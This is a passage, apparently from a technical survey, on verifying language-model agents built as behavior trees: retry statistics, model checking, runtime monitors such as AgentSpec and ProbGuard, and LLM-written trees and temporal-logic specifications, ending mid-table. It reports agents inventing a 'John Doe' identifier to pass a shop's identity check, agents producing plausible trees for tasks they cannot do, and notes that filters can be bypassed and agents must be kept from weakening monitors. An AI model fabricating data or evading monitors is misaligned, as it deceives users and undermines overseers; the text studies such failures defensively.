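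If the engineer knows only the correlation ρ between attempts, a rule of thumb from *UpSkill* (2026) treats k attempts as about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the EditCode example, ρ is 0.58, so three attempts count as about 1.4 independent ones, which gives a success probability of 81%, close to the true 79.8%. For many attempts, the rule overestimates the success probability, approaching 87% while the true limit is 80%.

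A model's first-try success rate is a poor guide to how much retrying helps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports arithmetic tests in which a small model solved 8% of one set of problems on the first try and 98% within 32 tries. A larger model started at 14% on a different set but reached only 84%.

### Changing something between tries

A fallback can also hand a failed task to a different model. In image editing, *RetryRoute* (2026) found that a retry succeeded only 17% to 53% as often as a first try, but that another model often succeeded. Different models can still share weaknesses. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 series of 20 requests, with each request building on the code left by the last. Two models first failed at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected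 if their failures were independent. The benefit of a second model therefore has to be measured on the tasks in question.

Giving an agent new information also makes a retry different from the first try. Cuadron and Gupta's agents repaired a third to a half of their mistakes in one round when told only that their work had failed a check. Restarting without that message did not help. For two of the models, repeating the message raised the share of repaired mistakes from about 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, whereas independent tries would have reached 94%. Naming the failed tests once worked as well as about three rounds of the bare message. The coding agent already gets this information, because EditCode receives the output of the last test run.

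Retries also give an imperfect check more chances to accept bad work. Suppose that, in the example where 20% of tasks are impossible, the check accepts every correct repair and a random 5% of incorrect ones. Only 2% of the repairs it accepts on the first try are wrong. On the third try, about 48% are wrong, because most of the remaining tasks are impossible. *RetryRoute* therefore advises placing less trust in a pass that comes on a later try.

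The sequence formula can be nearly right for a long series of requests even when their outcomes are far from independent. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time. The formula predicts that they would complete 20 in a row 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time, and they completed 39% of the series without a failed request or broken test. However, all ten agents completed the same 16% of the series on their first attempt, and none completed another 16%. If the agents' failures had been independent, each of those groups would have contained less than one series. Within a series, a request also failed about twice as often if the agent had left an unnoticed mistake in the code it built on. A leaf's success rate can therefore depend on what earlier leaves did, even when they all returned Success.

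### Calculating a probability for a language-model agent

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm calculate the probability that a run of a Markov chain meets a given requirement. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) contrasts this with simulation because Storm analyzes the whole chain and its result has only a small numerical error.

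Several researchers now apply these tools to language models. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Storm on a model whose decisions depend only on the current state. One example query is the probability that an agent eventually runs out of fuel. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) sets probability thresholds for plans, such as at least 0.8 for reaching each goal and at least 0.7 for avoiding a moving obstacle. These methods need a finite list of states, like the table for a neural network, and the language model must not respond to anything outside that list.

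Most agents keep a record of earlier steps, which makes the right states hard to choose. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives them from recorded runs. Its software groups similar steps into states, such as planning or reading a tool's output, and counts how often an agent moves from one state to another or ends in success or failure. It then tests whether the state before the current one helps predict the next. If so, the agent's behavior depends on history that the chain leaves out. On seven controlled sets of runs, the chain's predictions of success within a given number of steps differed from the results in held-out runs by at most 5.3 percentage points. The method has not yet been tested on raw records from real coding and customer-service benchmarks. *ProbGuard* (2025) also learns a chain, which its monitor uses to predict violations.

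An engineer can also leave the language model's choices open and assign probabilities only to the rest of the system. The result is a Markov decision process, and a checker can calculate the highest and lowest probability of an outcome over every way of making those choices. Suppose a gripper drops an object on 1% of trips, independently each time, and the tree allows at most ten trips. Whatever the language model chooses, the probability of a drop is at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The proof requires the gripper's failure rate but no assumption about the language model, so it combines well with a leaf contract.

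### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

Statistical model checking avoids building the whole chain by simulating a model many times and counting the runs that meet the requirement. *AS2FM* applies this to complete robot systems, including the behavior tree, the code behind its leaves and the messages between programs.

Its case study is the assembly robot that did not detect when it dropped a block. The robot was required to either finish moving the block or, if the move was aborted, start its recovery routine within a time limit. The estimated probability of meeting this requirement was 0.499. The tree used a plain sequence, which checked for a fallen block before the move started but not during it. In the model the block falls half of the time, so the robot failed in about half of the runs. After the researchers replaced the sequence with a reactive one, which repeats the check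 on every tick, the estimate was 1.

The saved runs showed what was wrong, much as a counterexample would. The estimate of 0.499 comes directly from the assumed chance of a fall, so we can infer little from it about the physical robot. If blocks fell only 5% of the time, the same faulty tree would score about 0.95. An estimate of 1 would not prove that the tree always succeeds, since the sample could easily miss a failure that occurs in one run in 10,000.

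*AS2FM* also compares its speed with BehaVerify's on a robot that travels to random goals on a square grid. BehaVerify was faster on grids up to size 110. On larger grids *AS2FM* was faster, and its running time grew linearly with grid size while BehaVerify's grew exponentially. This is a single example, and *AS2FM* rejected another from the BehaVerify paper on the grounds that it favored BehaVerify's optimization. BehaVerify's result is also stronger, because it searches every reachable state while *AS2FM* samples runs. The number of runs *AS2FM* needs does not depend on the number of states in the model, so much of the difference in scaling comes from its weaker guarantee.

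A simulator has to make every choice that an exhaustive checker can leave open. For a language-model leaf, it can either draw a random result using a measured success rate, which brings back the problem of correlated tries, or call the real model, which is slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) called the real model in a social simulation with one language-model agent. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. Each run needed 61 calls of about 7 seconds each.

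### How many runs are enough

Twenty runs sufficed there because the results hardly varied and the researchers accepted a fairly wide margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is always enough. If *p* is the true probability, *p̂* the share of *n* independent runs that succeed, and ε the largest acceptable error, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

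n ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01, the setting in *AS2FM*, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. An error of 0.05 requires 738 runs, while an error of 0.001 requires more than 1.8 million. Raising the confidence adds far fewer runs than reducing the error, and 99% confidence with an error of 0.01 requires 26,492 runs. At the speed of the social simulation with a language model, 18,445 runs would take about 95 days on one machine.

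Fewer runs can be enough when the engineer only wants to show that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is *q*, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *q* is 1%. So 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day could still average nearly ten failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

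These numbers assume independent runs, but *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.78 between repeated runs of one agent on the same task. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks with ten attempts each, they are equivalent to about 37 independent runs by the rule of thumb from *UpSkill*, and 37 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 8%. For a fixed budget, it is better to test more tasks with fewer attempts each.

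An engineer can also use a sample of past cases to set when a leaf asks for help. Conformal prediction does this when a language model judges the leaf's condition. Suppose the engineer has 99 cases with known answers. For each case, they record a penalty, which is higher when the model gave the right answer a lower probability. The 90th smallest penalty becomes the threshold. On a new case, the leaf computes the penalty for each possible answer in the same way and keeps the answers whose penalties are no higher than the threshold. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the right answer is among those kept with probability at least 90%. The leaf returns a verdict if exactly one answer is left and otherwise calls a person.

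The 90% is an average over all cases, including those that go to a person. If the leaf keeps both "yes" and "no" in half of the cases, all its errors fall in the other half, where as many as 20% of the verdicts could be wrong.

### When an estimate stops applying

An estimate applies to the model version, task mix and environment that the engineer sampled. More runs make it more precise but do not make it apply to other conditions.

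Even two models from the same company can differ greatly. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39% of the series of requests, while Claude Opus 5, released two months later, completed 62%. An update can also make a particular leaf worse.

An agent's overall success rate can change when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a coding agent succeeds on 95% of easy repairs and 40% of hard ones. If 90% of the repairs are easy, its overall success rate is 89.5%. If users come to trust it and send it as many hard repairs as easy ones, the rate drops to 67.5%. An engineer who records the rates for easy and hard tasks separately can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix, but a new kind of task needs new tests.

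The environment matters in the same way. A tool may start returning its output in a different format, or a data service may take longer to update, so that a previously reliable postcondition is now checked too early.

Attackers pose a more serious problem because they choose inputs rather than drawing them at random. Suppose a guard wrongly approves one request in 10,000 from ordinary users. An attacker who finds one such request can send it repeatedly, and the guard may approve it nearly every time. The rate among ordinary users doesn't measure how hard such a request is to find. Dantas and colleagues cite evidence that even leading models resist basic attacks poorly when they work as multi-step agents. Tests with simulated attackers measure success only against those attackers, and a new one may do better. The safety proof for the coding agent avoids this weakness because it covers every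 edit that an attacker could persuade EditCode to make.

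## Runtime monitors and what they can stop

A runtime monitor checks a run as it happens, so it can show that the current run is going wrong, which success rates from past runs can't. It doesn't have to predict what a leaf will do, so it works the same way for a language model as for a fixed controller. However, its verdict covers only what has happened so far in that one run.

### From a formula to a verdict

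Suppose the coding agent must not deploy until a reviewer has approved. In LTL, this is (not Deploy) U Approve. Software can translate the formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads the run one step at a time:

```
Waiting  → Waiting    if Deploy does not act
Waiting  → Finished   if the reviewer approves
Finished → Finished   always
```

In *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024) build BehaVerify's monitors from automata of this kind, which they generate with an existing tool, LTL2BA. These are Büchi automata, which accept an infinite run if they can pass through an accepting state (here Finished) infinitely often. Several transitions may apply at the same step, so the monitor tracks every state the automaton could be in.

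If the set becomes empty, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the verdict is "violated". If the set contains an accepting state in which the automaton can stay whatever happens next, the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise, it is "not yet known". While the coding agent edits and tests, the automaton can only be in Waiting, so the verdict remains "not yet known". Approval adds Finished to the set and satisfies the formula. If Deploy acts before any approval, neither transition out of Waiting applies, so the set becomes empty and the formula is violated.

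Which verdicts a monitor can ever reach depends on the formula:

| Requirement | Can a finite run satisfy it? | Can a finite run violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| G (Deploy acts → the tests have passed) | no | yes |
| F (Deploy acts) | yes | no |
| (not Deploy) U Approve | yes | yes |
| G F (Deploy acts) | no | no |

The first requirement is a safety property, so a monitor can report an untested release as soon as it happens. The second is a liveness property, so it could still be met however long the monitor has waited. The last requirement asks for infinitely many releases, so a monitor would return "not yet known" forever.

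### Turning "eventually" into a deadline

Many robot requirements take the form "one event must eventually follow another." No monitor can show that a robot has violated such a requirement, so Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification of Deliberative Policies*, add a time limit, which turns the liveness property into a safety property. For example, a robot that must head for its charger within 30 seconds of a low-battery signal has violated the requirement if it hasn't done so by then.

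A monitor needs only a countdown to check that a required response follows a trigger in time. In the version that *ProbGuard* uses for traffic rules, the monitor is idle until the trigger occurs, then starts counting down. It returns to idle if the response occurs in time, and otherwise enters a violation state permanently. If the trigger occurs again during the countdown, the monitor doesn't need a second one, since a response in time for the first trigger is also in time for the later ones.

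An agent that misses a deadline might still have finished with more time. A longer deadline causes fewer false alarms about slow runs but delays the detection of stuck ones. Colledanchise and colleagues use a countdown that decreases when the tree receives a tick. If a language-model call blocks the whole tree, the ticks and the countdown both stop, so a deadline on such a call needs a clock outside the tree.

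### Monitors on messages between components

Colledanchise and colleagues place their monitors outside the tree. In their system, each leaf calls a small program known as a skill, which exchanges messages with components such as the battery reader and the navigation software. A monitor receives a copy of each relevant message and checks it against a requirement written in a timed logic.

They wrote two requirements for a robot that travels to a location and recharges when necessary. The battery reading must never fall below 20%. If it is 30% or lower while the robot is on its way to the location, the robot must set off for the charging station within a chosen number of ticks.

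The monitors were tested by deliberately causing violations. In one simulation, the battery level was set to 10% by hand. In another, a bug made the skill that checks whether the battery is above 30% return Success at levels as low as 20%. The third test used R1, a wheeled humanoid robot. A person with a joypad repeatedly drove it away from its charger until the battery reading fell below 20%.

The monitors detected all three violations. The bug in the skill is the most interesting because the leaf's code differed from its intended behavior, so a proof that assumed the intended behavior would have missed it. Three deliberate faults are little evidence of how often the monitors would miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and Colledanchise and colleagues give no figure for the monitors' overhead.

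The monitors can detect a violation, but the tree cannot react to one. The monitors also check only the messages that components publish, so if a broken sensor kept reporting 50% charge, both requirements would hold while the real battery ran flat.

### Monitors that the tree can react to

BehaVerify's contingency monitors let the designer choose where in the tree to use a monitor and how the tree responds to each verdict. Serbinowska and colleagues developed them after verifying a drone controller on the assumption that the drone moves at most one grid cell at a time. When they flew the drone faster, it could hit obstacles or get stuck in loops. They therefore let it move two cells at a time unless either of two monitors reported a violation, in which case it could move only one. The first monitor checks whether the planned move would hit an obstacle, and the second checks whether the drone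 is about to reverse direction.

The second monitor shows what Serbinowska and colleagues mean when they write in the 2026 BehaVerify paper that such monitors allow "detection of liveness violations". The liveness property in the drone example is that the drone always eventually reaches its goal, unless the goal is inside an obstacle, but the monitor checks that the drone never makes a 180-degree turn between consecutive moves. In the 2024 paper, they state that this is a safety property and that they call it a liveness specification because it helps to protect the real liveness property.

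A reversal is an imperfect sign that a drone is stuck. A drone may need to reverse to leave a dead end, and one that circles the same four cells forever never reverses. Serbinowska and colleagues translate the monitors back into BehaVerify's input language and check them together with the tree. The checker finds a collision if they remove the obstacle monitor, and a run in which the drone moves back and forth between two points forever if they remove the reversal monitor. They do not claim that these monitors would make every tree meet its requirements.

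With both monitors in place, the drone was proved to avoid obstacles. Proving that it always reaches its goal took about 25 minutes on a 9-by-9 grid, the easiest in the study, and was not completed for any other grid. The evidence that the drone reaches its goal therefore comes from the model checker and covers only that grid.

They measured the monitors' running time on grids from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50, in 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 moves each, and subtracted the time the program needed without monitors. The results were close to those for monitors from NASA's Copilot, an established monitoring tool. However, Copilot reported reversals one step late. The delay would be harmless if the monitor only logged reversals, but here the drone would turn back before the tree could slow it down.

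A third tool, NuRV, includes a model of the system in each monitor. Such a monitor can sometimes refute a liveness property, because it can detect that the goal has become unreachable in the model. Including the model makes the monitors much larger. NuRV's smallest monitor file took up 26 megabytes, compared with 582 kilobytes for BehaVerify's largest. The system model would also help little with a language-model leaf that may return anything, since some continuation in the model would nearly always reach the goal.

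### Running the formal model itself

In Ingrand's design, an engine called Hippo runs the robot from the verified Fiacre model. A monitor is another process in this model, with access to the model's variables and clocks. Ingrand's example is a mouse that recognizes triple clicks. The monitor starts timing after an earlier click, and if the triple click is complete within 50 milliseconds, it reports that the player is probably using a cheating device.

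Ingrand tested the survey drone by injecting random faults, such as a drop in the battery level or a loss of localization, while Hippo ran its tree. The drone landed as intended. These tests did not expose the error in the same tree that makes the drone ignore a critical battery level on the way to its charger. A monitor for the stricter battery requirement could have reported that error on the tick when it occurred.

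Ingrand calls the overhead negligible but gives no measurement. The drone's compiled model has 497 places and 1,113 transitions, which is small compared with ordinary software. Hippo runs up to seven actions at once in separate threads.

### Detecting a violation and preventing it

To prevent a violation, a monitor must hold each action until it has checked whether the action is allowed. The coding agent's monitor can do this if it sits between Deploy and the release service, where it can refuse a request to release an untested program. If it instead reads the log entry that Deploy writes after each release, it can report an untested release only after users already have the program.

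Some violations do not begin with an action that a monitor can refuse. For example, no monitor can stop a battery reading from falling to 19%. The robot has to respond earlier, so the requirement to leave for the charger at 30% is more useful than the one about 20%. A monitor also cannot make EditCode write a working repair.

The monitor receives only the events that engineers have arranged to send it. A monitor on Deploy would not detect a release started by the program under test, so the leaf contract's permissions and sandbox are still necessary. They must also keep the agent from weakening the monitor.

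Events rarely capture what a text means. A monitor can check that a customer-service agent looked up an order before sending a message about it. Those events usually don't show whether the message promises a refund that the company doesn't offer. Engineers can have a language model check for this and send the result to the monitor as an event, but the monitor is then only as reliable as the model.

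### Rules for language-model agents

Rule-based monitors for language-model agents usually check each proposed action before it runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response. One of their examples concerns bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
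enforce user_inspection
end
```

When a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, a runtime monitor can allow the transfer if Bob is the user's son but require the agent to ask for confirmation if Bob is a new colleague. The monitor can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have a language model reconsider the step.

Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, all hazardous actions by simulated household agents in ten categories, and all traffic violations in the driving scenarios they tested. The rules add only milliseconds. These are strong results for known hazards, but they depend on how accurately the rules' conditions detect those hazards. For example, `is_to_family_member` needs a correct list of relatives, and a condition that checks for destructive commands can be bypassed like any other shell filter.

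Newer systems also check the order of actions. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a list of blocked tools and safe orderings in advance, and ordinary code checks each tool call against the list. The model's prompt includes an instruction not to block ordinary tools for deleting, sending or transferring things, because users often have good reasons to request those actions.

Agent-C, which Dantas and colleagues describe in their survey, applies ordering rules while the model is generating a tool call, so the model produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, the share of behavior that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the agent's task completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%, so enforcement doesn't always make an agent less useful.

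### Warning before a violation

*ProbGuard* predicts violations with a Markov chain learned from recorded runs. Each state combines a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. During a new run, PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and the monitor intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

In one example, an agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The predicted probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning names the rule, the current situation and the evidence for the prediction, but the agent can ignore it.

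Dantas and colleagues cite a household study in which this prompting method reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37% compared with the same agent without a monitor. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home. *ProbGuard* reports that the monitored agent kept 80.4% of the baseline's task completion, so if the unmonitored agent finished half of its tasks, for example, the monitored one would finish about 40%. The survey instead gives 80.4% as the completion rate itself. A stricter version that halts the agent reduced unsafe behavior by 93.60%, but it also lowered task completion more.

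The researchers also tested the monitor on seven driving scenarios in the Apollo simulator, whose driving software contains no language model. The monitor gave a warning before every violation. At the loosest threshold, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The 15.84 seconds, which the survey quotes as a warning time without false alarms, is the best case at that threshold, and 0.01 seconds is too short for almost any response. Stricter thresholds gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead. Each scenario's model was built from only 30 recorded runs, far fewer than the method's statistical guarantee requires, so the results show that the warnings can be useful but do not guarantee that the probabilities behind them are accurate.

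*ProbGuard* adds less than 50 milliseconds per check for household agents and about 100 for driving. That delay is short compared with a language-model call that takes seconds, but it is as long as an entire tick of Ingrand's drone.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for the early warnings as Very Low, the lowest of four levels, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They do not rate the 65.37% separately, but it comes from the same single study.

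### What happens after a refusal

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment cited in the survey, in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked but fewer than 5% of tasks were both safe and correct in most settings. Its results support a more limited conclusion than the one in the survey.

Sah and colleagues tested two fairly small open-weights models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In the monitored version, the same model also acted as a verifier, which read the company's rules and could reject proposed actions. The table compares this version with an agent that had no verifier. A task counts as safe and correct if the agent reached the right final state without breaking a rule on the way.

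| Model and tasks | Correct, no verifier | Safe and correct, no verifier | Correct, with verifier | Safe and correct, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe successes were rare without the verifier and did not become rarer with it. The share of correct tasks also hardly changed. These figures don't support the survey's summary of the finding, "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the rate of safe successes. The verifier failed to make the agents' work safe, and its clearest drawback was that agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

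The 94% is also only the share of rule-breaking proposals that the verifier caught for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the shop tasks. An audit found that this model had used made-up identifiers in 93.7% of its runs on those tasks. If violations in so many runs were only the 6% that the verifier missed, it would have had to reject several thousand proposals on these tasks alone, but the whole study recorded about 2,400 rejections or short series of them. The 94% therefore probably leaves out many of the violations that the audit counted.

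In one run without a verifier, a customer did not want to share identifying details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postal code 12345, the simulated shop accepted this as identification, and the agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues propose that ordinary code should reject any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session's records. A monitor could enforce this rule exactly, because checking it requires only events and stored values, not an interpretation of meaning. Sah and colleagues have not yet tested the rule, and passing the check would not show that a real identifier belongs to the person in the conversation.

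The verifier also could not rule out an unsafe action, only delay it. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the agent's last proposal so that the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 runs, one of which ended in success.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as Very Low too, because it comes from one study in one narrow setting. Larger models may also recover better from a refusal. In one airline run, the verifier rejected a booking change because the agent had not checked the customer's identity. The agent apologized, asked for the missing details and completed the task safely. Across the whole study, runs with a verifier rejection succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejections or tool errors and 7.7% for runs with both.

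In a behavior tree, the designer can decide in advance what happens after a monitor blocks an action. Suppose a monitor blocks `Deploy` because the reviewer approved an older version of the program. If `Deploy` simply returns Failure, the coding agent's tree moves on to `EditCode`, which may alter a program that was ready for release. A better tree would have a branch that asks the reviewer to look at the current version. A model checker can prove that the tree always takes this branch when the monitor blocks `Deploy` for this reason, whatever the language model does, but it can't prove that the reviewer will answer.

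## Trees and specifications written by a language model

A language model can work inside a leaf, but it can also write the tree, extend it while it runs, or translate the owner's requirement into temporal logic. A model checker can find errors in a tree but cannot detect that a requirement is wrong.

### A tree written before it runs

A language model may write a different tree each time someone asks for one, but a saved tree stays the same. If all its leaves run ordinary code, a checker can verify it like a tree written by hand. Unlike trees from synthesis algorithms that are proven to build correct ones, trees from a language model have no guarantee of correctness, so each new tree needs a check.

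If the check fails, a program can return the counterexample to the model and ask for another tree. Unlike an error-prone judge, a sound checker never accepts a tree that violates the requirement, however many trees it checks. It may still accept a useless tree, such as one for a coding agent with no `Deploy` leaf.

*Towards An LLM-Driven Unified Conversion Framework for BT and FSM* (2026) uses such a loop to convert behavior trees into state machines and back. The NuSMV model checker tests whether the new version preserves the original's behavior, so the requirements come from the original.

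A new task usually has no original to compare with. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, describe a system for farm robots that produces both the mission and the requirement from a user's description. For example, the user might ask the robot to take the temperature at the northernmost tree and then, depending on the reading, either measure carbon dioxide or take a thermal picture. The system has four steps:

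1. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the mission as a structured file. Software can convert this file into a behavior tree for the robot and into a model for the SPIN model checker.
2. A separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4, which does not see the file, writes an LTL formula for the same mission.
3. A program generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the user's description. If they don't, step 2 is repeated.
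4. SPIN checks every run of the mission against the formula. If it finds a violation, the first model rewrites the mission.

The researchers tried 14 missions five times each, and 63 of the 70 attempts produced a verified mission that matched the user's intent. Eleven missions succeeded every time. The two least successful missions succeeded twice each, and both used vague wording, such as "low" instead of a temperature. One of them had succeeded in all five attempts when its wording was exact.

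One farmer asked for a 300-foot row on a field that measures about 285 by 275 feet. The language model had the field's dimensions, but its mission would still have taken the robot off the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin appear to count this mission as successful in all five attempts. SPIN could not detect the error because the formula described the order of the tasks but not the edge of the field. The system's formulas cannot use "always", but they could require the robot to stay on the field until the mission ends if the model of the mission included distances.

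The system also treats a formula as correct once GPT-5 has approved its sample runs. If the formula is wrong, SPIN may reject a correct mission, and the first model will then rewrite the mission to fit the faulty formula.

*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) uses simpler checks, without a model checker. The coding agent requests a "contract" from the robot's software, listing the robot's skills, their parameters and the permitted inner nodes. The contract can also include templates for common patterns, such as searching several places in turn. The robot's software rejects trees with syntax errors, unknown skills, unsuitable parameters or forbidden nodes, and the agent can try again up to five times. The table shows the results for 110 simulated tasks.

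| Model | Templates | First tree valid | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 110 | 106 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 108 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 31B | yes | 99 | 91 |
| Gemma 4 31B | no | 97 | 55 |

Without templates, Gemma failed 55 tasks, and in 50 of them its tree had passed all the checks. Of those 50 runs, 37 ended in a failure, timeout or error, as happens when a robot tries to grasp an object while already holding one. The other 13 ran to the end without reaching the goal. A model checker could find the grasping fault before execution if an engineer supplied models of the skills and the requirement G (Pick starts → the gripper is empty).

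A valid tree can also do something other than what the user asked. Salfity and colleagues gave the agents ten requests that the robot had no skills for, and the agents refused only five to seven. For example, when asked to call an elevator, an agent could build a valid tree that made the robot drive somewhere and wait. In tests on a real robot, the agents eventually produced a valid tree for each of 14 tasks, but one tree made the robot spin continuously when the user had asked it to pan back and forth.

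### A tree that grows while it runs

In ReAcTree, an agent node can expand the tree when a subgoal is difficult. The model outputs a type of inner node and a list of smaller subgoals, and the program adds that node with a new agent under it for each subgoal. The new agents can expand the tree further.

A proof made before the run does not cover these additions, because a new branch can produce runs that the formal model lacks. Suppose EditCode could add this branch to the coding agent's tree:

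```
Sequence
├── FixTypo     (language model)
└── Deploy
```

This `Deploy`, unlike the original, has no `TestsPassed?` before it, so it can release untested code. Dantas and colleagues call plans generated during execution an open problem for the field, because static methods need the complete graph in advance.

One solution is to recheck the tree before each change takes effect. For a small tree with few variables, BehaVerify can do this in less than a second, which is short compared with many language-model calls, but Ingrand's check of the Nav2 tree took more than an hour and a half. The check has to cover the agent's state when the change takes effect, because flags on the blackboard may already be set. If every version of the tree is safe from the state where it starts, the whole run is safe.

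That reasoning does not work for liveness. Each version of the tree might guarantee deployment within ten ticks, but if the model replaces the tree every nine ticks, the agent may never deploy. A liveness proof therefore also needs a limit on the number of changes.

The alternative is to treat the entire growing part of the tree as a single language-model leaf that may do anything its contract allows. `Deploy` and its conditions stay in a fixed outer tree. The model can add any branch without a new proof, provided that nothing in the branch can release code, set `passed` or change the outer tree. This takes less work than rechecking but is less flexible, because it also rules out new branches that would use `Deploy` safely. The program must also keep ticking the outer tree while the inner part works. In ReAcTree, an agent node that expands waits for its new branch to finish, but a battery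 check higher in the tree should still run during that time.

Choi and colleagues tested this flexibility on household tasks in which the robot often doesn't know which room an object is in. With Qwen 2.5 72B, a planner that combined 50 plans sampled in advance reached the goal in 9% of tasks. A single agent that chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one reached it in 26%, and ReAcTree reached it in 48%, even without its shared memory of object locations. Choi and colleagues did not test a fixed tree with language-model agents in its leaves, so it is unclear how much of ReAcTree's gain over the single agent comes from adding branches during the run and how much from dividing the task into subgoals. Only four of the 39 failures they analyzed came from wrong or missing subgoals, but ReAcTree cannot revise a wrong one.

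### Translating requirements into logic

Few owners can write temporal logic, so they may want a language model to translate their requirements. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field and report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were correct on one benchmark. Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4o scored 24.8% without special training and the best model, Gemma 2 27B, scored 34.2% after training on the task. The study also tested o1-mini and two smaller Gemma 2 models.

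The models had to translate descriptions of planning problems, such as restacking blocks, into PDDL, a language that lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A program then tested whether each translation was equivalent to a reference, ignoring differences in object names. A planner could solve 94.4% of GPT-4o's translated problems, but about 70% of its translations were solvable and wrong. Some of these errors were differences in convention, because the models often added object types that the benchmark does not use.

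Newer models do much better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 300 of the benchmark's problems. On the first try, Qwen3-Coder 30B scored 15.2%, Claude Haiku 4.5 58.0%, Gemma 4 31B 61.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 79.7%. In 58 of the problems, the text contradicted the reference answer, so Sonnet 4.6 solved 239 of the 242 solvable problems. Such contradictions affect about a fifth of the full test set, too few to explain GPT-4o's low score.

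*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) used about 60 problems from the same benchmark and allowed up to two repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 translated all of them correctly, GPT-5.5 93% and GPT-4.1-mini 27%. The 2024 figures no longer describe the strongest models, though some smaller ones still score in that range.

PDDL problems of this kind describe a start and a goal, whereas temporal logic also has to express what happens in between. Results there vary widely:

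- *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports perfect or nearly perfect scores on most of its requirements. On one of them, however, models often wrote the if-then in the wrong direction.
- In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o translated only 8.3% of requirements correctly, mainly because it used names that did not match the ones it had been given. Ordinary code can at least reject names that are not on the list.
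- *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) gives an aerospace example in which GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple "not" when it meant "until". The resulting formula can be perfectly well formed.
- In *LTLGuard* (2026), constrained decoding and retrieved examples helped a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model raise its share of correct formulas from 31.4% to 67.1%. But 92.8% were well formed, so about a quarter were well formed and wrong.

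*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) finds that success falls as formulas become larger and nest more temporal operators. High scores on short requirements may therefore not carry over to complicated ones.

### A wrong formula that approves a faulty tree

The coding agent's owner wants it to deploy only if the tests have passed since the last edit. Suppose a language model translates this as "the tests passed at some time before deployment". To write both versions as formulas, let `everPassed` become true the first time the tests pass and stay true from then on. As before, `tested` is true only if the current version has passed:

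```
Intended:   G (Deploy acts → tested)
Translated: G (Deploy acts → everPassed)
```

The agent's original tree, which did not clear the `passed` flag before an edit, could release untested code in three ticks:

| Tick | What happens | `tested` afterwards | `everPassed` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EditCode changes the program, and the tests pass. | true | true |
| 2 | EditCode changes the program again and returns Running, so the tests do not run. | false | true |
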